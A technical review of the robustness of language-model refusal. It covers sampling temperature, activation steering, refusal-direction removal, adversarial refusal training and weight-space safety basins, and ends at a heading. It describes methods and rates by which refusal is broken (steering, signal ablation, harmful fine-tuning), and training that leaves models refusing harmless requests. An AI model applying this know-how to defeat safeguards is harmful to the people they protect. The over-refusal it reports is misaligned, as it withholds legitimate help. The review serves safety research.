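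Farid tested this on 40 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In each model, 37 of the 40 prompts ended in a loop. The text inside a loop is fixed, so the scores from one greedy run give the exact chance of escape at every temperature. Farid estimated the barriers from how that chance changed with temperature, and the estimates differed from the measured gaps by a median of 6.9% in GPT-2 and 5.7% in Pythia.

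The barriers grew while the model stayed in the loop. Each repetition adds text that makes another likely. In GPT-2, the median gap was 0.36 in the second repetition, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. The gaps then levelled off, so a model sampling at any temperature above zero will get out eventually, though perhaps long after the reply should have ended.

Farid also tried raising the temperature whenever GPT-2 entered a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts with exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The noise changed the wording but did not remove the context that favoured repetition.

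### What the escape law would predict for refusal

Applying this law to refusal is an analogy, since Farid studied only loops. Suppose that the first word of a refusal has a score 6 higher than a single rival, and that every other token is too unlikely to matter. The chance of not starting the refusal is

e^(−6/T) / (1 + e^(−6/T))

which is 0.25% at T = 1 and 4.7% at T = 2. Doubling the temperature makes the failure 19 times as likely.

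The chance of departing also rises with the number of rivals and the number of tokens at which the model could depart. With 20 rivals, all trailing by 6, the chance at a single token is 4.7% at T = 1 and 50% at T = 2. With one rival trailing by 6 at each of the first ten tokens, the chance of departing at least once would be 2.4% at T = 1 and 38% at T = 2.

However, any different token breaks an exact loop, whereas a model that doesn't write "I'm sorry" may still refuse by writing "I cannot". The formula gives the chance of leaving a particular wording, which is at least as large as the chance of leaving refusal that way.

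### Refusal under sampling noise

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how well real refusals persist at higher sampling temperatures. They gave seven open chat models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten replies per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and three judge models voted on whether each reply was still a refusal. Incoherent text did not count as a refusal. In the table below, the three middle columns cover WildJailbreak, the largest of the three prompt sets, and the last column covers all three sets.

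| Model | Still refusing, T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | Refused prompts with a non-refusal in ten tries, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.0% | 90.6% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 14.5% |
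| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% | 15.6% |

Refusal weakened in every model as the temperature rose, as the analogy predicts, but the size of the effect does not fit a single barrier of 6. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% of samples at T = 1.0 to 6.2% at T = 2.0, far less than the 19-fold increase expected from such a barrier.

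Part of the reason is that the models did not sample from all tokens. Most used top-p truncation, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Farid's analysis of loops gives the temperature up to which the leading token faces no competition at all, if it has one rival:

T ≤ Δ / ln(p/(1 − p))

For a gap of 6, this limit is 4.3 at Qwen2.5's setting of p = 0.8 and 2.04 at the p = 0.95 used for Qwen3.8 and the Gemma models. A refusal with that gap would therefore have been certain to begin at every temperature in the study, so the failures must have come from smaller gaps, from several rivals at once, or from later in the reply.

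The gaps are probably smaller on a minority of prompts. If every refused prompt had the same 6.2% chance of a non-refusal, about 47% of the prompts would produce at least one non-refusal in ten tries. The measured share for Qwen2.5 was 25%, on a slightly larger set of prompts. Failures therefore cluster on some requests, presumably those the model only just refuses. This would also explain why temperature has only a mild effect, because a choice that is nearly even at T = 1 is still nearly even at T = 2.

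The wording of Qwen2.5's refusals changed far more than the decision to refuse:

| Sampled reply to a harmful prompt that Qwen2.5-7B had refused | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal worded in some other way | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Noise often made the model depart from the phrase "I'm sorry, but I", yet it usually refused anyway. This is good evidence that refusal during generation is broader than any one phrase, much as GPT-2 stayed repetitive after its exact loops ended.

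The new wordings may be less secure, though. Howard and colleagues tracked a late-layer dictionary entry in Qwen2.5 that is associated with refusal. It was active at 56% of the first four token positions in samples that repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal, compared with 26% in samples that opened with a different known refusal phrase. They did not test whether such refusals are easier to disrupt later, and the entry may respond partly to the stock wording itself.

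### How much the first tokens decide

The idea that refusal depends mainly on how the reply opens goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mostly over the first few tokens of the reply. In their experiments, a model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when they only made it more likely to open with a refusal. Trained models also lost much of their safety once a reply had begun without one.

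Howard and colleagues' study includes a test of this idea, although they ran it for another purpose. SafeDecoding adjusts only the first two tokens of a reply, moving them toward the choices of a model with extra safety training, and ordinary sampling produces the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2.0, it raised the share of refusals that survived from about 92% to between 98.0% and 99.7%, depending on the prompt set. It also made the model refuse many harmless requests. On JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, the model answered 34% of the harmless requests, down from 88%. Adjusting two tokens was enough to turn many answers into refusals, so the single induced refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct was probably not a fluke.

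The model seems to have largely settled on refusal before it writes the opening tokens. From the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, Howard and colleagues' classifiers predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy reply would be a refusal in all seven models (0.992 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance). The first words express that earlier state and also help to maintain it, since every later token can attend to them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this maintenance to models learning to continue text consistently, which makes further refusal likely after a refusal opening and further compliance likely after a compliant one. On this account, the barrier to leaving either state would grow as the reply gets longer, as with Farid's loops.

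Researchers have proposed two kinds of training remedy. Qi and colleagues introduced one, constrained fine-tuning, which protects what the model has learned about the first few tokens during further training. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) groups it with SafeDecoding as a defence that uses shallowness instead of removing it. Such a defence strengthens the model's tendency to begin with a refusal but does not teach it to recover after a bad start.

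The other remedy moves the decision later in the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then an explicit decision that governs the rest of the reply. The paper compares the model's predictions with those of an unaligned version at each token. The predictions differ throughout the assessment, differ most near the decision, and then gradually converge. A stray first word should therefore do less damage. But since the two models make nearly the same predictions after the decision, the training probably does little to help the model correct a wrong decision.

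A model may still recognise harm late in a reply, even when it does not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Hidden states at these tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies got longer. The signal was much weaker at the last word the model had written, so the information needed for a late refusal is available but does not show clearly during ordinary writing. This is another case of a model recognising harm without refusing, and the 2026 paper on consistency concludes that training should connect recognition to "stable recovery throughout generation".

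### Whether leaving is easier than returning

If refusal is mostly shallow, a model might leave it easily and rarely return. The toy model can show this imbalance. The text already written can be treated as the steady pull of 0.03 per layer toward compliance that left refusal only 0.45 from the ridge. Compliance then rests at −1.13, so returning to refusal takes a single push of more than 1.46, while leaving it takes just over 0.45. If the text already written were a refusal, it would pull the other way and swap these two thresholds. The toy model therefore predicts that the easier direction depends on what the model has written so far, and that neither direction need be easier at the very start of a reply.

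In Howard and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused 1,019 of 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding and did not refuse the other 281. At T = 2.0, 6.2% of the samples for the first group were coherent non-refusals, while the published totals imply that about 15% of the samples for the second group were refusals. By this rough comparison, noise moved replies toward refusal at more than twice the rate it moved them away. The 281 prompts may lie closer to the boundary, however, so the difference does not show that refusal is the more stable state. Every sample also began from an empty reply, so the comparison measures how noise affects which state the model enters, not whether it returns to refusal after it has started to comply.

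Howard and colleagues found 31 such returns among 8,512 greedy refusals from the seven models. These replies opened as if complying and then declined, typically about 22 tokens in. In 29 of them the model declined before supplying any of the requested content, so these were early returns. The low count is little evidence of how hard it is to return, because it leaves out replies that began to comply and carried on. McKenzie and colleagues' restart rate of 7.0 to 13.5% does account for replies that carried on, but it concerns irrelevant text rather than compliance.

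To show asymmetry, a study would need to compare the chance of switching per token, not per reply. Suppose the chance is 0.1% per token in both directions. A refusal of 30 tokens would turn into an answer about 3% of the time, while an answer of 500 tokens would turn into a refusal about 39% of the time. Returning to refusal would look 13 times easier only because answers are longer. A fair test would use the same harmful requests for both directions, start from partial refusals and partial answers of equal length, and repeat the measurement at several lengths to see how quickly each state becomes harder to leave.

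Repeating the measurement at several temperatures would help explain any difference between the odds of leaving refusal and the odds of returning to it. If leaving has a logit gap of 6 and returning has a gap of 9, with one rival word each, the odds of leaving are 20 times the odds of returning at T = 1 but only 4.5 times at T = 2. That pattern would indicate that compliance is the deeper state. If the gaps are equal but leaving has 20 times as many possible words, the ratio is 20 at both temperatures, which would indicate only that there are more ways to begin an answer than to begin a refusal. Truncation would have to be off during sampling, since it can set either probability to exactly zero.

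Kompella and Mahajan repeatedly pushed Sarvam-30B's hidden state, which made the model refuse most of the harmful prompts it had answered before. Without an equally large push in the opposite direction for comparison, we can't tell from this result whether the model is easier to move out of refusal or out of compliance.

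## Random noise, worst-case pushes, and training against them

Noise added to a model's hidden states disturbs the computation within each pass through the layers, whereas sampling noise only changes which words the model picks afterward. Refusal usually survives random pushes of moderate size to the hidden states, but a push of the same length in a well-chosen direction can change far more replies. Researchers have therefore trained models to keep refusing under these targeted pushes. The training helps, but it is less clear what it changes. It may move the boundary farther from the refusing states, give refusal additional support, or just move the refusal signal somewhere else.

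### Matching size and checking coherence

A fair comparison uses random and directed pushes of equal length relative to the hidden state, at the same layer and on the same tokens. Otherwise a stronger effect may only reflect a longer push. Even in a fair comparison, a model can tolerate random pushes without correcting them, because they barely point toward the boundary between refusal and compliance.

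Most of the matched comparisons concern pushes toward refusal. In Sarvam-30B and Gemma 2 2B, these pushes worked several times better than random ones, as expected if the layers protect least against pushes along feature directions.

Researchers also need to sort the replies into refusals, coherent compliance and everything else. Suppose noise lowers the number of refusals from 100 to 60. If the other 40 replies are gibberish, the noise has damaged the model's language, and there is no evidence that it has moved the hidden states into a compliance basin. A count of refusals alone would be the same if those 40 replies were coherent compliance. If a study counts only harmful answers, a model too damaged to write a sentence would get a perfect safety score.

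### Random pushes in ordinary chat models

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the hidden states of three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They added each vector at one layer, on nearly every token of the prompt and the reply, and tried 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests. Without the added vectors, the models complied with none of the requests.

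In the main test, the push was 0.75 times the length of the average hidden state in Llama and 0.5 times in the other two models. Llama gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. At this strength, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%, so the model was still largely intact. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so more than 4.6% of Llama's replies may have stopped being refusals.

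A random push is almost at right angles to the hidden state, so a push of 0.75 turns the state by about 37 degrees. That is close to the 40 degrees at which the plateaus in GPT-2 small ended, although the models and tests differ. With a disturbance this large sustained over the whole reply, Llama still avoided harmful compliance in about 95% of cases, which is substantial tolerance despite the failures.

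Llama's failure rate varied by topic, from 0.1% for requests about economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception. The rate also varied by direction. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced the random vectors with 1,000 entries from a sparse autoencoder dictionary, the average was again 4.6%, and 817 entries produced a harmful answer to at least one request. If all the entries had been equally effective and the failures independent, about 99% would have done so. Some directions are therefore considerably more damaging than others, though even the most damaging one worked on only 35 of the 100 requests. An average rate does not show this variation in how far the boundary is from each request.

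The damaging dictionary entries were nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so they did not simply cancel the refusal signal. The researchers suggest that the pushes interfere with how the middle layers form that signal. In Llama, pushes at early and middle layers did the most damage, and late ones did much less. This seems to contradict the prediction that recovery grows with the number of layers left, but the test varied more than that number. A push at a middle layer also changes what later attention reads from every token, whereas by the late layers attention may already have carried the decision whether to refuse to the reply.

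On a single request, Falcon's rate of harmful answers peaked at 3% with a push of 0.75. The rate fell with stronger pushes because the replies lost coherence, so the drop doesn't show that Falcon resists strong noise better than moderate noise. Llama's rate on the same request reached 18% with a push twice as long as the hidden state.

Directions built from contrasting examples have more systematic effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested such directions together with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal. Depending on the direction, steering raised the jailbreaks' success rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, which they attribute to overlap with refusal directions. These numbers are not comparable with the 4.6%, because the prompts were already attacks.

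### Random pushes in looped models

In looped models, recovery from noise depends on how the prompt reaches the loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* compares two designs. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, and later rounds receive only the state that the loop passes on. In a re-read loop, the prompt enters again every round, and the state starts as random numbers. The researchers added noise once, to the loop's starting state at the last token of the prompt.

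Noise with 50 times the norm of the state barely changed refusal rates in the re-read models. Under the two strongest noise levels, Huginn-0125 lost 14 of its 90 refusals and gained 15 among its 1,260 other answers. The wording of the replies changed more than the refusals did, as it did under sampling noise.

A one-number example shows how such a loop can forget any push without treating all prompts alike. Let e be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and let each round apply

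x → 0.5x + 0.5e

Every starting state ends up at e. After 16 rounds, the number that Huginn ran, a push of 50 has shrunk to 0.0008. An ordinary transformer can't contract everywhere in this way, because its hidden state has to carry the prompt. The looped models had also been trained to recover, since their training started from random states, and the noise never affected the copy of the prompt that they repeatedly took as input. They did recover, but this is little evidence about ordinary chat models.

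The carry loops were fragile. With noise twice as long as the state, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety prompts instead of 73%, while its text remained fluent. Of the 73 replies that were no longer refusals, only 12, about one in six, complied with the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began reasoning but never reached an answer. The same noise raised the refusal rate in the two versions of Ouro trained for reasoning, to 42% and 82%. With noise four times as long as the state, all the carry models wrote broken or unrelated text. A picture with only two hollows, one for refusal and one for compliance, leaves out these other outcomes.

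### Whether losing the refusal signal is the worst case

Random noise rarely finds the nearest edge of a basin. Adversarial training instead looks for the most damaging push and teaches the model to withstand it. If z measures how strongly a model with hidden state h prefers refusing to complying, the aim is to choose weights that maximise the average of

min z(h + δ), over all pushes δ no longer than ε

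Finding the worst-case push for every training example takes a lot of computation. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) propose removing the refusal signal instead.

The researchers give two kinds of evidence for this choice. First, successful jailbreaks from four methods all moved hidden states against the refusal direction, and most stopped working when the researchers restored the refusal signal to its normal level, so weakening that signal is part of how these attacks succeed. Second, the researchers ranked a push along the refusal direction against 99 random pushes of the same length by their effect on the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the top.

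The ranking compares pushes of equal size, and it shows that the refusal direction is far more damaging than random directions, which is a weaker claim than "worst case". Among 99 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the one best aligned with any given direction typically has only about 4% of its length along it. Almost any direction with a systematic effect on refusal would therefore rank above them. To establish a worst case, the researchers would need to search for the most damaging push of that length and show that the refusal direction does nearly as much damage.

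### Training a model to refuse without the usual signal

Yu and colleagues modified ordinary fine-tuning. Every four steps, they remeasured the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They trained the model to answer harmless requests as usual and to refuse harmful ones, sometimes with the refusal signal missing from its hidden states. The data included 150 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from the XSTest test set. The finished model runs without any intervention. The method needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, while two rival methods that search for damaging pushes need about ten times as much computation as this method.

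The table compares the original models with versions given either ordinary or adversarial refusal training. The jailbreak column shows the average over the four attack methods.

| Model and training | Harmful replies without the refusal signal | Harmful replies to jailbreaks | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 53.3% | 16.6% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 16.5% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
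| Adversarial training | 10.4% | 7.8% | 97.6% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.6% | 70.9% | 92.4% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 70.0% | 41.6% | 88.4% | 58.2% |
| Adversarial training | 21.1% | 18.4% | 88.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 92.8% | 34.8% | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 44.2% | 26.5% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training | 18.8% | 9.2% | 88.7% | 52.4% |

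Adversarial training made all three models much more robust, with almost no loss of knowledge. It also caused no more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training did. The over-refusal test is fairly easy, though, because its 100 prompts come from the same collection as the 150 used in training.

In Llama, the largest gain was against the disturbance the model had been trained on. Another method, latent adversarial training, searches for damaging pushes to the hidden states. On Llama it did better against one kind of jailbreak (9.1% harmful replies, compared with 13.3%), but the model still gave harmful replies 45% of the time when the refusal signal was removed. Training against some pushes therefore doesn't protect a model equally against all of them.

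In stability terms, the results best fit the view that refusal gained extra support. Merely moving the signal to another direction would not have shielded it from the training, because the researchers kept remeasuring it. The sample replies also suggest that the model can return to refusal during generation. With the signal removed, the adversarially trained Llama opened one reply with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and then refused. The original model tended to open in a similarly chatty tone but continue with the harmful answer.

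Some jailbreaks still worked against the trained models when they made the model answer in Italian or in colloquial English. As a remedy, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring the refusal direction from more varied instructions. They did not measure how large a push the trained models could withstand, so the distance to the boundary is unknown.

### Robustness gained by refusing everything

A model can also become robust by refusing more of everything. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this process in Mistral-7B in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They used R2D2, a method that keeps updating a pool of jailbreak prompts while it trains the model to refuse them. At several points in training, they measured the success of both a fixed set of attacks and new attacks made for the model at that point, as well as the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

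| R2D2 training step | Fixed attacks that succeed | New attacks that succeed | XSTest safe prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered clearly helpfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

The attack results alone made the model look perfectly safe at step 50. The attacks began to work again as the model became more useful. The fixed attacks also greatly understated the problem at step 250.

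The toy model shows the same trade-off. A steady pull of 0.03 per layer, this time toward refusal, raises the push needed to leave refusal from 1 to about 1.46, but a push of only 0.45 is then enough to get a harmless request refused. If the pull is strong enough to remove the compliance state, every request ends in refusal, given enough layers, much as at step 50. Refusal is harder to leave because the boundary has moved away from it and toward, or past, the harmless requests.

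The trade-off can be less severe. Yu and colleagues also trained a Mistral model with R2D2, and it still answered 80% of XSTest prompts. They used different training data and started from a version already tuned to follow instructions.

Lan and colleagues then looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's predictions on safe prompts. Through step 100, the best direction came from layer 23 or 24. At steps 250 and 500 it came from layer 0, and the part of its score that measures control over refusal had fallen from about 0.97 to 0.20. Late-layer directions could still distinguish harmful from safe prompts, but altering them now changed predictions on safe prompts too much for them to qualify.

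A change of angle does not explain the robustness either. By step 500, the relevant directions had turned by up to 43 degrees under R2D2, but they had turned by up to 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning left the model much easier to attack.

The effective rank of the candidate directions stayed between 1.23 and 1.27, so the researchers conclude that refusal did not spread into more dimensions. This is weaker evidence against extra support than it seems, because they calculated the rank from average differences between harmful and safe prompts, which would miss support that varies from prompt to prompt. They also did not equalise the vectors' lengths first, so a few long vectors could dominate the result.

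At steps 250 and 500, removing the top three selected directions stopped all the fixed attacks, but the model then refused 97 to 99% of the safe prompts. At step 50, the same kind of removal stopped the model from refusing safe prompts, but every reply to the separate harmless test prompts was empty or nonsensical. These directions evidently affect both refusal and usefulness.

Lan and colleagues limit their conclusions to one model and say they have not established independent routes to refusal or robustness against adaptive attacks. They write that showing independent routes would require removing one signal and finding that the model still refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones.

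### Varied refusals and stable rank

Refusal might gain independent support if training did not teach it the same way every time. To test this, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* uses stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads over different directions:

sr(M) = (sum of the squares of all entries in M) / σ_max(M)²

Let each row of M be the hidden state for one harmful request, minus the average hidden state for harmless requests. Compare two pairs of rows:

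- (3, 1) and (3, −1). The squares add up to 20, and 18 of that lies along the first coordinate, so the stable rank is 20/18 ≈ 1.11.
- (3, 0) and (0, 3). The squares add up to 18, with 9 along each coordinate, so the stable rank is 2.

One divided by the stable rank is the share of the total squared length that lies along the strongest direction. This share is 90% for the first pair and 50% for the second. A disturbance that removed everything along that direction would leave very little of the signal in the first pair.

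The same formula measures repetition in opening words, which the study links to low rank. Consider a table with a row for each example and a column for each opening word, where each row has a 1 under the word that opens the example and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of this table is the number of examples divided by the count of the most common opening. If ten refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 10/10 = 1. If five begin with "I", three with "Sorry" and two with "No", it is 10/5 = 2. If five openings are used twice each, it is 10/2 = 5.

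In OLMo-2-1B, the refusal matrix for 60 harmful requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. The study then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. It compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the time. Versions trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing the usual refusal direction reduced their refusals less.

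This is consistent with refusal having more support, but a high stable rank does not show that the supports can replace each other. Suppose refusal of fraud depends only on one direction and refusal of violence only on another. The rank is 2, but removing either direction would still disable refusal of one kind of request. The boundary for any one request may be just as close as before.

The experiment also has practical limits. It used a small model trained to refuse harmless questions, and it tested the loss of only one direction. Varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence, according to the study. Varied training data may also fail to produce varied replies. In a separate comparison, the openings the model wrote were much less diverse than those in the dataset.

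### Telling a wider basin from a moved signal

Pushing the trained model along the old refusal direction can't show what training changed, because the model should resist that push better under all three explanations. Researchers would have to measure the refusal direction again in the trained model, then test how large a push toward compliance it withstands and whether it still refuses when the new refusal signal is lost entirely.

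| What training changed | Push withstood along the old direction | Push withstood along the new direction | Refusal when the new signal is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary is farther away | Larger | Larger | Mostly fails |
| Refusal has independent support | Probably larger | Probably larger | Mostly survives |
| The signal has moved | Larger | About the same | Mostly fails |

Researchers should again measure the push relative to the length of the hidden state, since training could increase that length. They would also need to search for the most damaging push, because the boundary may have moved closer in a direction that nobody measured. For each setting, they would have to count coherent answers to harmless requests and find the smallest push that turns those answers into refusals. If the boundary moves away from refusals only by moving closer to harmless answers, training has not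 made harmful and harmless requests any easier to keep apart.

None of these measurements shows whether the layers actively bring a disturbed state back. To test this, an experimenter would apply the same small push before and after training and compare how much of it remains at each later layer. If less remains after training, the layers have become better at correcting it. If the same amount remains but the model refuses more often, training has probably moved the boundary or added support for refusal elsewhere. Either gain is specific to the trained weights, so later fine-tuning can erode it.

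## Weight changes, which alter the dynamics themselves

How a model recovers from pushes is weak evidence of how it will respond to a weight edit, because the edit changes the layers that produce the recovery. The edit can move the refusal state, narrow its basin, or remove it, as a small constant did in the toy model.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training changed the refusal direction, and the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the instruction-trained model.

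Only further training can undo an edit to the weights, so we can assess stability in weight space by measuring how far the weights can change before the model stops refusing, and where further training moves them.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how much random change refusal can withstand. With θ for the weights and d for a random direction, they tracked

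f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where S is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. They scaled d layer by layer to the size of the existing weights, so α = 0.1 is a change one tenth as large as the weights themselves.

Peng and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. In all four, S stayed close to its original value up to some α and then rose almost like a step. They named the flat region the safety basin and found it was wider in larger models. They also defined a score, VISAGE, as the average of 100 − S over α between −0.5 and 0.5. Llama 3 scored highest and Vicuna lowest.

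This basin is a plateau in the space of weights. It tolerates changes to the weights but does not pull the model back, so a model moved halfway to the edge stays there. The basin also depends on the prompt. Removing the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from an older Mistral model lowered the score from 74 to 21 with the same weights.

The sharp edge may come partly from scoring each whole reply as either a refusal or not. If a refusal word leads its rival by 6 points and each step away from the original weights reduces that lead by 1 point, the model refuses through the fifth step and complies from the seventh, even though the lead shrinks at a constant rate. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins when they scored finished answers as right or wrong, and smooth curves when they scored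 probabilities. They doubt that thresholds fully explain the basins, because the wording often changed inside a basin while the answer stayed correct.

The two groups disagree about how models behave outside the basin. Peng and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, and they report that text outside the basin was still fluent. Chen and colleagues report that models lose all their capabilities there. In some models, the edge of the basin may therefore mark where the model breaks down generally rather than where it starts to comply.

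Fine-tuning can quickly move a model out of the basin. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on small sets of harmful examples, and its failure rate on a set of 520 requests rose from 0.2% to between 85% and 95%. When they placed the weights from each round of training on the line between the original and final models, each round was farther from the original, until the model had left the basin. When they mixed in an equal number of safe examples, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing.

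Vicuna, which has a lower VISAGE score, ended up at 89 to 97%. The researchers conclude that the score predicts how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning, but two models that differ by a few points are weak evidence for that.

### Random changes and chosen ones

The basin describes only random directions, and the formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) includes this restriction. Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the most damaging one they could find by optimisation. For random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. Along the most damaging direction, all the capabilities they measured collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Hidden states show the same contrast between random and damaging directions, but a model has billions of weights and a hidden state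 has only thousands of coordinates, so random sampling is far more likely to miss a damaging direction in the weights.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues extended the line from Qwen2.5-7B to each of three fine-tuned versions of it. Safety behaved much as it did along a random direction when the line led to an official update by the model's developers. The basin was narrower and its edge sharper along the line to a version trained on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Safety collapsed almost at once along the line to a version trained on harmful examples, though mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

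They also proved that a wide basin gives some protection against every direction. Let p be the average safety score when random noise of standard deviation σ disturbs the weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance D, the average score of the noisy fine-tuned model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guarantee then drops to 50% at D = 1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.004.

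That distance is tiny. Changing each of 7 billion weights by one ten-millionth moves the model by 0.008. The random noise has a length of about 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 250, some 65,000 times the guaranteed distance. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and real models may well withstand more. But the width of a safety basin puts almost no useful limit on what a deliberately chosen change to the weights can do.

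### Elasticity, or where further training leads

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to move a model back toward the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits. Imagine that one model of limited size has to compress three datasets together: a huge pretraining set, a small alignment set that teaches behaviour such as refusal, and a still smaller set that stands for later fine-tuning. As the third set grows, the model compresses the other two less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

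loss on alignment data ≈ k × loss on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. If one spring is 1,000 times stiffer than the other, a pull on the pair stretches the soft one 1,000 times as far.

The proof assumes that the data has a particular statistical form and that the model learns all three datasets jointly, whereas developers train on them in sequence. The comparison with springs can also mislead, because a model changes only when trained on new data, unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released.

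Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning a base model, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. The second direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were sizeable (0.159 against 0.202) and some negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The lower loss may also mean only that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

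In the second, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe data started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found a return to baseline when a second round of training reversed the first, but there the return was rapid however long the first round had lasted.

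In Ji and colleagues' tests, larger models lost their safety faster at first, even though they have wider safety basins. These results are compatible because the basins describe random changes to the weights, while training on unsafe conversations pushes the weights in a very particular direction.

If elasticity is right, pretrained behaviour is the stable state in weight space and refusal is a displacement from it. But training a model on unsafe conversations itself pushes it toward unsafe replies, so the second experiment cannot separate that push from a pull toward pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test, and the outcome depends heavily on the data.

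Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples per run. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Refusal weakened in 54 of 63 runs on general or coding instructions, but in only 3 of 42 runs on school mathematics or medical exam questions. Dataset size alone cannot explain this difference, because every run used the same number of examples.

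Training can also restore refusal. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models in which a weight edit had cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. They used a general instruction dataset in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and one model returned to its original rate. In a separate test with reinforcement learning on other data, the refusal rate stayed at 7%. So pretrained behaviour is not the only state these models can settle into. A few examples of refusal can be enough to move a model back toward refusing, at least if it was able to refuse before.

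### Training against tampering

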